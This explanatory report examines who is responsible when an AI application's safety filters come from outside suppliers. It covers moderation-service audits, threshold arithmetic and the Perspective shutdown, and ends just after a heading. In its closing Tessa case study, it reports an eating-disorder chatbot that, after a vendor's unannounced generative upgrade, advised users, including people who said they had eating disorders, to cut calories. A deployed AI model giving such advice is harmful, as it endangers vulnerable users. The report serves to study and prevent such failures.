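# Who is responsible when an AI application's safety checks come from outside suppliers

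## The parts of an AI application and the firms that supply them

An AI application is a product, such as a chatbot, a hiring tool or an image generator, that runs on a trained AI model. Few companies build every part themselves. A *model maker* trains the underlying model and supplies it to others, usually over the internet. A cloud company rents out the computers the model runs on. An *integrator* combines the model with an interface, instructions and filters, and a *deployer* makes the result available to users. The integrator and deployer are often the same firm. The model, hosting, filters, instructions and interface together form the *application stack*.

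A *safety layer* is any part of the stack meant to prevent harmful input or output, such as a content filter, the refusals trained into the model, or a person who reads flagged conversations. Firms can buy these too. A *moderation service*, for example, is software, usually rented over the internet, that scores text or images for harmful content. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, regard this division of labour as a sign of a healthy industry because it cuts costs and lets each firm specialise. It also means that when a product hurts someone, one company may have been able to prevent the harm, another may be able to explain it, and a third may have to pay.

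### One message through the stack

Suppose a school-software firm sells a tutoring chatbot for teenagers. It buys access to a language model, and rents hosting from a cloud company and a self-harm filter from a third company. The firm combines these parts and runs the chatbot for subscribing schools, so it is both integrator and deployer.

| Part | Supplier in the tutoring example | Other possible suppliers |
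|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The filter company | The model maker, the host, the integrator |
| Instructions to the model | The school-software firm, on top of the model maker's own | A school that customises its tutor |
| Model with trained refusals | The model maker | The integrator, if it adapts a freely downloadable model |
| Output filter | The filter company, plus the host's default filter | The model maker, the integrator |
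| Human escalation | The school-software firm and the school | A contractor that reviews flagged chats |

Late one evening, a fifteen-year-old who is stuck on an algebra problem types that she can't do this any more and doesn't want to be here, though she may only mean the algebra.

Her message goes first to the self-harm filter, which returns a score. OpenAI's moderation service, for instance, gives each category of harm a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning more confidence that the text falls in that category. OpenAI leaves it to the customer to decide whether to block the message, send it to a reviewer or act against the account. So the filter company controls the classifier, but the school-software firm chooses the score at which a message is flagged. If the firm has set that threshold at 0.8 and the girl's message scores 0.7, the message passes.

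The firm's software then attaches the deployer's instructions, called a system prompt, which the user never sees. They tell the model to act as a patient tutor and, perhaps, to give a helpline number to a pupil in distress. The model maker also has instructions, which take precedence. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how application builders can add to the model maker's instructions without seeing them, so in some supply chains no single party is well placed to know the complete set. The paper also reports tests of six commercial models with descriptions of 50 demographic groups, in which a model's output differed depending on whether the description was in the system prompt or the user's message. A firm that moves a line about its pupils between the two may therefore change the tutor's replies without meaning to.

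The next part is the model. Its maker decided during training which requests it refuses and how it responds to someone in distress. The school-software firm can test this behaviour and choose a different model, but it usually cannot inspect the model's internal workings. The host may add a check at this point. Microsoft, for example, runs both the prompt and the reply through a group of classifiers on its Azure cloud service. Customers can attach their own filter configuration, but most need special approval to override the default one, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum. The cloud company therefore controls a safety layer that the school-software firm did not select.

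The reply also needs checking before the girl reads it. OpenAI can return moderation scores with a generated reply, but the model still generates the reply as normal. OpenAI tells developers in its guide to review the scores before showing the text to anyone, and the integrator's code determines whether that happens. A chatbot that displays words as they arrive may show her a bad reply before any check has finished.

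Finally, a person should get involved when a score is high. The firm decides who receives the alert and how quickly, and the school decides whether anyone is on duty at 11 p.m.

### Sound parts, unsafe product

Even if each of these parts does what its supplier promised, the chatbot can still fail the girl. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out that statistical guarantees may not hold once someone combines several systems, and that different firms may have tested their components against different threats. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) give the example of a CV-reading program that may show no bias on its own but contribute to discrimination once an employer connects it to a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off score.

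The simplest failure is a harm that no layer covers. The self-harm filter might detect suicide and self-injury, and the host's filter might detect sex, violence and hate, so only the model itself would be left to handle a pupil's questions about extreme fasting. Coverage also varies by medium. OpenAI's general moderation model accepts text and images but does not classify audio, and Microsoft does not apply its content filter to audio models such as the speech recogniser Whisper. If the school-software firm adds a voice feature, it has to make sure that a text filter checks the transcript.

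A filter can also be available but switched off. A developer must request OpenAI's scores to receive them with a reply. If a programmer adds a second route to the model, say for a new quiz feature, and forgets to include that field in the request, the replies will still be fluent but will come without scores. The firm might also turn off the self-harm filter for English lessons because it keeps flagging *Romeo and Juliet*, and then forget to turn it back on.

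Suppliers also change their parts after the sale. OpenAI warns in its guide that it plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation service, so customers' rules based on scores may need recalibration. Microsoft publishes no changelog for its filter and can retune the classifiers without changing the version number that customers see, according to an answer in Microsoft Q&A's *updates to content filtering*. An upgrade may improve the filter on average but lower the score of one kind of message from 0.82 to 0.75. If the tutoring chatbot uses a threshold of 0.8, it will stop catching those messages, even though the school-software firm has changed nothing. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues add that a downstream firm may be unable to undo the effect of such a change without switching suppliers.

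An overloaded filter returns an error or no answer. The integrator's code must then either hold the message back ("fail closed") or let it through because nothing flagged it ("fail open"). Microsoft advises developers to check that the filter's result contains no error object, but this check is easy to leave out because the chatbot works without it. But if the code fails closed and the filter is down for an hour during the school day, every pupil loses the tutor for that hour.

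Mutual reliance is the hardest failure to see from inside any one company. The filter company lets its classifier miss more harmful content because customers complain about false alarms and it expects the model to refuse the worst requests anyway. The model maker expects deployers who serve children to add a filter. The school-software firm doesn't test the model or the filter very hard because it has bought both protections.

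### What a second layer is worth

How well two layers of protection work together depends on how often the second misses what the first missed, and neither supplier's test report includes that rate. Suppose an application receives 1,000 harmful messages and has two layers, a bought filter and the model's refusals, each of which misses 10% when tested alone. The filter lets 100 through. If the model's misses are independent of the filter's, the model misses 10% of those 100, and 10 messages end in harm.

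That second step assumes independence. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(model misses, given that the filter missed)

If the model misses 60% of what the filter missed, then 60 messages get through, six times as many. The model's overall error rate need not have changed. It misses those 60 and another 40 among the 900 that the filter caught, which makes 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, exactly as advertised. Given two layers with 10% misses each, the joint total can lie anywhere from 0, when they never miss the same message, to 100, when they always do and the second layer adds nothing. (Measured error rates for real filters are the subject of the next section; the figures here are only for illustration.)

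There are good reasons to expect overlap in what the layers miss. A hint tucked into a complaint about algebra is harder for any classifier to catch than a plain statement, and new teenage slang is new to everybody's training data. If the filter company built its classifier on a model from the same model maker, the two products may also miss the same things, and the school-software firm might never learn of the connection. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues describe supply chains as graphs in which each firm knows only the links a few steps away, and call what happens among more distant suppliers "hidden interactions".

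Only the school-software firm is placed to measure how often the filter and the model miss the same harmful messages, because it deals with both suppliers. The filter company sees messages and its own scores, but not what the model did next. The model maker sees what reaches the model, but not the filter's scores. Even the school-software firm cannot measure this from its ordinary traffic, because a message that both layers miss raises no flag. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful. In a million messages, the 60 harmful ones that get past both layers are mixed in with nearly a million others. A reviewer who read 10,000 of these at random would find 0.6 harmful messages on average, or 0.1 if the misses were independent, which is too few to tell the two cases apart.

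A deliberate test works better. The firm collects 1,000 messages already known to be harmful, runs each one through each layer separately, and counts those that both miss. But to see what the model does alone, the firm has to stop the host's filter from blocking anything. On Azure, setting the default filter to label messages without blocking them requires Microsoft's approval, according to the answer on Microsoft Q&A. The result also goes out of date as soon as any supplier updates its part.

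Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that in hiring systems, no single actor can see enough to audit the integrated product, even with full cooperation. This seems too strong for counting the messages that both layers miss, which requires only inputs and outputs. Explaining why both missed the same message, however, does require access to the inside of each layer.

### Many hands and a short horizon

*Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) lists four barriers to holding anyone accountable for what computers do: the problem of many hands, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and the ownership of software without liability for it. The problem of many hands is that when several people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to assign responsibility to any one of them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer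 and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the same four barriers to machine learning.

Since 1996, the people who build the parts of an application have moved into separate companies. A software vendor then might combine other people's components into one product and ship it on a disk. Today, as Cobbe and colleagues describe, each supplier keeps its component on its own machines and under its own control while customers build on it, so the supplier can change the component without telling them. Large suppliers also have more bargaining power because they hardly depend on any one customer. They can offer standard contracts that reserve the right to change or withdraw the service and disclaim responsibility for what happens through its use.

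Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point in a supply chain beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but often nothing further. In the example, the filter company knows that a school-software firm is its customer, but it may not know that thirteen-year-olds use the product at night. The school-software firm knows its pupils but does not know who labelled the filter's training data. A proper risk assessment requires knowing how a part was made and how people use it, and often no single company knows both.

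*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft helped to fund, identifies a similar problem from a regulatory perspective. It gives three reasons why a firm at the end of the chain may not know of a risk: a supplier knows about it and keeps quiet, most likely for commercial reasons; the supplier does not know either; or the risk arises only when the parts interact. A duty to disclose would help in the first case, but in the third somebody has to test the assembled product, because disclosures from separate suppliers would not reveal the risk. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible, while giving its suppliers duties that match their knowledge and control. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that organisations can use any boundary between them to deflect blame to the other side.

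Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The engineers consistently acknowledged that their systems could do harm but nearly always treated dealing with it as someone else's job. One who worked far upstream compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another, in the middle of the chain, assembled translation demos from existing components and thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A third, who worked close to the end users of a virtual-reality product for defence clients, was glad that programme managers stood between him and the customers.

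Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the long-standing practice of dividing software into self-contained pieces so that nobody has to understand the whole. They thought the engineers were stating what they believed to be fact rather than making excuses. Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common the attitude is or how often it leads to harm. But they do make it more plausible that a filter company and a model maker would each rely on the other, since neither would have to act in bad faith.

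Researchers have recently begun to measure AI supply chains. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues described them as graphs and showed, with proofs and experiments, that explanations of an AI decision become less faithful as the chain behind it grows longer and wider. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) studied who supplies whom. They started from 36 large model makers, collected more than 13,000 public documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract every business relationship mentioned in them. This yielded about 9,700 organisations. Of the 50 relationships the researchers checked by hand, 45 were right in every detail, four had sources that they could not check, and one had the wrong status.

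Among companies in the network, the best-connected 10% account for about 80% of the ties and about 85% of those that concern AI models. Concentration has been rising since the end of 2023, even as the number of companies grows. Counting only the supply of goods and services, 852 organisations are within two steps downstream of OpenAI. In one recorded chain, ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. A change at a large model maker can therefore affect hundreds of firms, including some that have no contract with it. But these figures count relationships rather than money, and a search that starts with model makers will place them at the centre of the network. A contract between a school-software firm and a small filter company would probably never appear in a press release, so the map is least complete where outsourced safety layers are likely to be.

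### Preventing, paying and explaining

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three things: who must prevent the harm, who must compensate the victim, or who must explain what happened. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility more finely, into halting a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing the next one. In the tutoring example, the filter company may be the only one able to fix the classifier, the model maker may be the only one able to explain the model's reply, and the girl's family may sue the school-software firm.

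For compensation the law has a settled vocabulary, though its details vary from country to country.

- *Negligence* is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would take in the same position. The victim has to prove the carelessness and show that it caused the harm.
- *Strict liability*, in the case of products, is liability for a defect without proof that anyone was careless.
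- *Joint and several liability* means that the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the liable parties.
- *Recourse* is the right of a party that has paid the victim to recover a share from the others who are liable. (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues use the same word for halting a harm.)
- An *indemnity* is a promise, usually in a contract, to cover another party's losses from certain claims.
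- A *liability cap* is a contract clause that limits what one party can recover from the other.

Suppose a court awards the girl's family $1 million and holds the school-software firm and the filter company jointly and severally liable, half each. The family collects the full $1 million from the school-software firm, which can then claim $500,000 from the filter company. But the firms' contract caps liability at one year's fees, $40,000. If the cap is valid and covers this claim, the school-software firm bears $960,000 of the loss for a failure for which the filter company was half responsible. An uncapped indemnity from the filter company for missed messages would have shifted the loss to the filter company. The family never signed the contract, so the cap does not limit what it could have collected directly from the filter company if it could identify the company and prove its case.

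The involvement of many firms matters most to a victim when fault has to be proved. Under negligence, the family has to show which firm was careless, but it can't see the evidence. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, this problem has already prompted arguments for strict liability, under which the family would not have to prove carelessness. Strict liability would not by itself produce an explanation, though, and a firm that pays without learning what went wrong may have the same failure again next term. An *accountability gap* exists when no party can be made to explain, correct or pay for the harm.

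A duty to prevent or to explain also does little when the firm that bears it lacks the means to carry it out. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. It places every obligation on the employer, while the vendor may decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi report that only 5% of employers posted the required results.

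## How well bought-in moderation services detect harmful content

In the tutoring example, the rented self-harm filter scores each message, and the school-software firm sets the threshold for action. OpenAI's service has thirteen categories, three of them for self-harm: a general one, one for stated intent and one for instructions. For each category, it returns a score and a yes-or-no flag. The customer can rely on the flags or set its own thresholds. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) points out that OpenAI does not disclose the thresholds it uses for its flags.

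A customer can automate decisions on clear cases and have a person review only the borderline ones. OpenAI advises developers to treat moderation scores as signals rather than automatic decisions, partly because a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

A score usually expresses confidence, not severity. On Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, a comment that scores 0.9 is more likely to be called toxic by a reader than one that scores 0.7, but it is not necessarily more toxic. A school that treats a high self-harm score as a measure of urgency may therefore send help first to a pupil whose need is less urgent.

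### An audit of five services

The largest independent test covers hate speech in English. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API (version 2), Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator (version 1.0), OpenAI's moderation service (text-moderation-001) and Perspective (v1alpha1).

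The researchers used four labelled text datasets, with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples. Civil Comments contains long comments, and HateXplain contains short, explicit posts. SBIC consists of real posts that often imply a stereotype without stating it. ToxiGen is partly machine-written and mostly avoids slurs. In the table, the first figure is the share of hateful texts the service missed, and the second is the share of harmless texts it wrongly flagged.

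| Service | Civil Comments (50,000 texts) | HateXplain (14,000) | SBIC (33,000) | ToxiGen (7,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| Google | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |
| Microsoft | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
| OpenAI | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | 33% / 6% |
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |

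The paper's figure of 33% for the share of hateful ToxiGen texts that OpenAI's service missed looks wrong. The reported error rates would give an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70%, which implies that the service missed closer to 54%.

How well a service detects harmful content depends at least as much on the kind of text as on the supplier. Jigsaw's Perspective wrongly flagged 3% of harmless texts in Civil Comments and 42% in HateXplain. Jigsaw reports an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective in its documentation. (AUC is the chance that a service scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Hartmann and colleagues also measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three collections.

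Results also differed by the group a text was about. ToxiGen has 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them hateful. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate reached 99% in the worst case. Services missed hate speech against disabled people especially often, and Microsoft's also tended to miss it when the targets were Asian or Latino. Texts about women generally got the most accurate treatment. Microsoft's AUC for LGBTQIA+ people on ToxiGen was 0.49, which is so close to chance that the customer cannot fix the filter by choosing a better threshold.

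To test whether the identity words themselves were responsible, the researchers changed only those words, for example turning "Being gay is great" into "Being straight is great". They built about 35,000 such pairs. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score on every service, and "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average. With that increase, a sentence that scores 0.6 about a straight pupil would score 0.84 about a gay pupil and be blocked at a threshold of 0.8. Words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered scores and helped hateful statements get through. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this experiment.

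Some of the measured errors may be labelling errors. Two of the researchers reread a sample of the errors and judged that 12% of OpenAI's supposed misses were not hateful and that 10% of its supposed false alarms were hateful.

### Newer versions and everyday messages

OpenAI has released a new moderation model since the audit, and Microsoft also offers Azure AI Content Safety. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the older Content Moderator gives yes-or-no classifications and supports only English for them, while Content Safety grades severity and supports several languages. The audit's percentages therefore do not cover every service a customer could buy today.

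Chance and Chang tested OpenAI's current moderation model and three freely downloadable filters on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. None of the four reliably matched their labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

A study of suicide risk is more relevant to the tutoring chatbot. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) used 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in crisis, which a psychiatrist sorted into four levels of severity. OpenAI's current model separated the two higher levels from the two lower ones well, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of dangerous posts found with the share of flags that were right; 1 is perfect.) When the model had to tell all four levels apart, its average F1 score fell to 0.40, and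 it put too many posts in the most severe level. A school could use such a filter to decide that somebody should look at a message, but not to decide whether to call an ambulance. Every post came from a suicide forum, so the study doesn't measure how often the filter would mistake a complaint about algebra for a crisis.

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether moderation filters would have stopped real chatbot failures. Researchers at the AI company Giskard gathered 68 publicly documented conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved and wrote a corrected version of each. Azure AI Content Safety, together with Microsoft's detector for manipulated prompts, flagged 33 of the 68 and one of the corrected versions. OpenAI's moderation service flagged eight and Perspective flagged seven, and neither flagged any of the corrected versions. All three services are still available,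 but Perspective only until the end of December 2026.

These low detection rates don't show that the filters were defective. More than a third of the incidents involved false information, and a filter for hate or violence cannot check facts. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, found a similar mismatch when they ran OpenAI's current moderation model on 258 counselling transcripts. It caught about 9% of the therapist replies that the researchers considered harmful or inappropriate. OpenAI does not offer the model for assessing counselling, but a deployer that buys "a safety filter" for a support chatbot may assume it covers bad advice.

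Tests like these can show which kinds of text a filter misses and for whom it makes the most mistakes. They cannot give the failure rate of a finished application, where the model may refuse a request that the filter passed, or a person may read a flagged conversation in time to prevent harm. Several of the services in *RealHarm* also judge each message separately, so they miss dangers that build up over many messages. A replay cannot show how a conversation would have continued if a filter had blocked an early message. The test also uses only public failures, which existing protections did not stop, so it does not count the incidents that a filter had already prevented.

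### When harmful messages are rare

Half of the texts in the Hartmann audit were hateful. Real traffic contains a far smaller share of harmful messages, so a flag is more likely to be wrong. Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter would flag 900 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged messages would be harmful.

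- Harmful messages blocked: 90% of 1,000 = 900
- Harmless messages blocked: 1% of 999,000 = 9,990
- Share of blocks that are correct: 900 ÷ 10,890 = about 8%

In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags:

share of blocks that are correct = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If half the content were harmful (*p* = 0.5), 99% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. A supplier that tests on an even mix can honestly report that figure, even though eleven of every twelve blocks will be mistakes when its customer uses the filter. Perspective's scores have the same problem because Jigsaw normalised them against an even mix of toxic and harmless text, as *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) notes.

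*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), a paper from the health-technology company Verily, tested OpenAI's current moderation model on 1,800 messages. The model caught 70% of the self-harm messages and correctly passed 83% of the others. Only 24% of its flags were correct, even though about 7% of the messages concerned self-harm. If only one message in 1,000 concerned self-harm, the same error rates would make about 0.4% of flags correct. The share would probably be higher for a tutoring chatbot, because Verily's set was about mental-health crises and many of the messages that didn't concern self-harm would have been easy to confuse with those that did. Verily was also comparing OpenAI's model with its own product, which performed better.

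A deployer that sees these numbers has a reason to loosen the filter by raising the score at which it blocks a message. Users complain about wrongful blocks, while a harmful message that gets through may go unnoticed. Reviewing all 10,890 flagged messages by hand, at a minute each, would take about 180 hours. Suppose that at the higher threshold the filter catches 60% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then blocks 600 harmful and 999 harmless messages, so about 38% of blocks are correct, but the number of harmful messages that get through rises from 100 to 400.

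Those extra 300 messages are the school-software firm's weak point in a dispute with the filter's supplier. If the girl's message scored 0.7 and the firm had raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the supplier can reply that its product detected the danger and the firm chose to ignore it. If the message scored 0.05, no usable threshold would have caught it, and the firm has a much better argument that the filter was at fault. Either way, the firm needs a record of the score and of the threshold in force that night. It could also argue that the lower threshold was never usable and that the supplier should have known how rare harmful messages are in practice. That argument depends on what the supplier had said about its product, and any liability cap in the contract is a separate issue.

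### What suppliers say about their own filters

Suppliers make few claims that a customer could hold them to. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the model's purpose as helping developers protect users and applications from possible harms. It reports an accuracy figure for each category, which is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all thresholds. The figure is 0.84 for self-harm in general but 0.67 for self-harm instructions and 0.64 for threatening harassment. These figures depend on how common harm was in the test data, so a customer cannot assume they apply to its own traffic. The document gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate at any threshold, and the tests date from September 2024.

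OpenAI reports that its moderation model is more accurate than the previous one across forty languages, but it doesn't give a figure for each language. Microsoft names eight languages in which it trained and tested Azure AI Content Safety, and warns that quality may vary in others. It tells customers that "in all cases, you should do your own testing". A school with many Polish-speaking pupils could therefore learn from Microsoft that Polish is not among the tested languages, but it would have to test for itself how well the filter works in Polish.

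Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety* makes the customer responsible for the use and implementation of the technology. Google goes further in a disclaimer for its Natural Language API, which Hartmann and colleagues quote: "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." Jigsaw gave customers the most help. It described intended uses, advised on thresholds and warned against full automation. The researchers found no guidance on thresholds from Amazon or for Microsoft's older service.

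Testing a filter properly is hard for a small customer. If the school-software firm tries 100 known harmful messages and the filter catches 90, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. The firm would also need thousands of harmless messages to check a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The supplier could run tests once for all its customers, but it doesn't know which threshold each customer will choose or who their users are.

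### The closure of Perspective

Google is closing Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help customers move. Jigsaw gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, and its users have included the *New York Times* and Vox Media.

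A product that still calls Perspective in January will get no score, and its code will either hold every message or let every message through. Some of these products have had help from the companies that connect them to Perspective. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion page for a plug-in to the forum software Discourse, users who asked about a replacement were advised to use Discourse's AI and automation features. A forum owner who doesn't read the page may not know that the protection is about to stop.

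An integrator that switches suppliers has to choose its thresholds again and repeat its tests. Perspective scores "toxicity", which is not a category in OpenAI's service, and a threshold of 0.8 on one service has no fixed equivalent on another. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including these two, and found that they classified identical content differently. The systems disagreed more about groups defined by education, interests or class than about groups defined by race or gender, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*.

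The closure also removes evidence, because once Perspective is gone, nobody can submit an old message to find out how it would have scored. Even while it ran, a new score was an unreliable guide to an earlier one, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored one well-known set of test prompts, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* comes with saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but these come from research collections and won't include a private message from a customer's forum. If someone sues in 2027 over a message that Perspective passed in 2026, the only record of its score will be whatever the deployer kept.

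## The Tessa chatbot: a supplier's change and a disputed approval

A supplier can also change a product while customers keep using it under the same name. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, took its chatbot Tessa offline because it had given users weight-loss advice. University researchers had designed Tessa to reply only from a script, but Cass, the company that ran the software, had since added a feature that could compose new answers. Cass said NEDA's contract, which is not public, covered the change, but NEDA said nobody had told it about the change.

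### A script as the safety layer

NEDA funded the research team in 2018 to find ways to use technology to reach people who never get treatment, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. The team, which included psychologists at Washington University in St. Louis and Stanford, turned an existing online course into Body Positive, a series of eight conversations with a chatbot. The team meant it for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. The software came from X2AI, which later renamed itself Cass.

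Tessa asked the user a question, sorted the answer as positive, negative or unsure, and sent a matching reply. People had written all of the replies, so Tessa could not recommend a daily calorie limit unless somebody had put one in the script. When a user asked about something outside the course, Tessa sent a line such as "I'm not sure how to best answer that question right now" and returned to the script.

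Scripted replies could still be harmful. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a user who answered "Don't eat" when Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal. Tessa praised the user's hard work. The researchers replaced the praise with neutral thanks, which still left the answer unchallenged. Seven of them read transcripts every month for six months, spending no more than 60 hours in total on about 52,000 user comments. Because each reply was a fixed line, no user would see a bad one again after it was rewritten.

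*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) disputes that Tessa was ever truly rule-based. It points out that an AI algorithm judged the tone of users' messages and that some replies were inappropriate. The paper is right about the algorithm, and Chan and colleagues also call Tessa a hybrid. But a simple script can also produce inappropriate replies, and software that chooses prewritten replies, even wrong ones, is easier to check than software that writes its own.

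### The trial of the scripted version

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomized trial of Body Positive in 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, with six months of follow-up. According to the medical news site MDedge, 352 of the women used the chatbot and 348 went on a waiting list. Their average age was 21.

Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group, by about 0.2 standard deviations at both three and six months, a small effect. Overall eating-disorder symptoms also fell more at three months, but not at six. The groups did not differ in depression, anxiety or how far they had adopted the thin ideal. The odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder at six months were 2.13 times as high in the chatbot group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). If, for example, 80% of the waiting-list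 group had remained free of one, about 89% of the chatbot group would have.

These results apply to the scripted replies and cannot show what a system that writes its own replies would tell the same women. Sharp and colleagues warn that results for a rule-based chatbot may not hold for an AI chatbot, and that results for an AI chatbot may not hold after a software upgrade. A generative chatbot therefore needs its own trial. In at least one study, summarised by Xi (2026) in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, users of a generative chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list.

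The two versions of Tessa are easy to confuse. The commentary *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence* cites a chatbot suspended in 2023 as an example of flaws occurring despite validation in randomized trials. If that chatbot was Tessa, the trial validated a different version from the one that failed.

### The upgrade and the early complaints

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year Cass added a generative AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, confirmed the change in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), he called it an "enhanced question and answer feature" and part of a "systems upgrade". Tessa could now compose answers to questions that the script did not cover, so the script no longer limited what a user might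 read.

Cass had other safeguards. Rauws said the feature drew only on authoritative sources and came with disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. But an authoritative source may well recommend losing one or two pounds a week, which is standard advice for people who need to lose weight for their health but dangerous for someone with anorexia. Tessa needed safeguards that depended on who was asking as well as on whether the answer was medically sound. *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (Chatterjee and Rascoe, 2026) reports a similar concern about general-purpose chatbots.

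In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorders charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to eat fruit instead of an "unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". NEDA passed them on, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws says that NEDA also reported an answer from the generative feature in early 2023, and that Cass dealt with it right away. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said she did not know which incident he meant.

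### The holiday weekend

NEDA had run a helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. On 31 March 2023, days after the helpline's staff unionised, NEDA told them that the helpline would close, with a "transition to Tessa" expected around 1 June. NEDA denied that the union was the reason, and Thompson later said that the charity had decided on the helpline and the chatbot separately.

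News of the closure led many people to try Tessa over the Memorial Day weekend in late May. One of them, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders. It was soon advising her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and hated her body. It still recommended a "safe daily calorie deficit", according to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023).

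When Maxwell posted on Instagram about her conversation with Tessa, NEDA's head of communications, Sarah Chase, accused her of promoting "a flat out lie". After Maxwell shared screenshots, Chase apologised and then deleted her own comments, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* (2023). NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after it received the screenshots.

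Cass counted about 25 harmful messages among the 25,000 exchanged that weekend, Thompson said in The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). Rauws also put the failure rate at 0.1%. That figure probably understates the risk to a user who asked about weight, because the total includes messages that users typed and a conversation contains many messages. If conversations averaged 20 messages and each harmful message appeared in a different conversation, 25 of 1,250 conversations, or 2%, would have been affected. The rate among people who asked how to lose weight could have been much higher.

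### Who approved the change?

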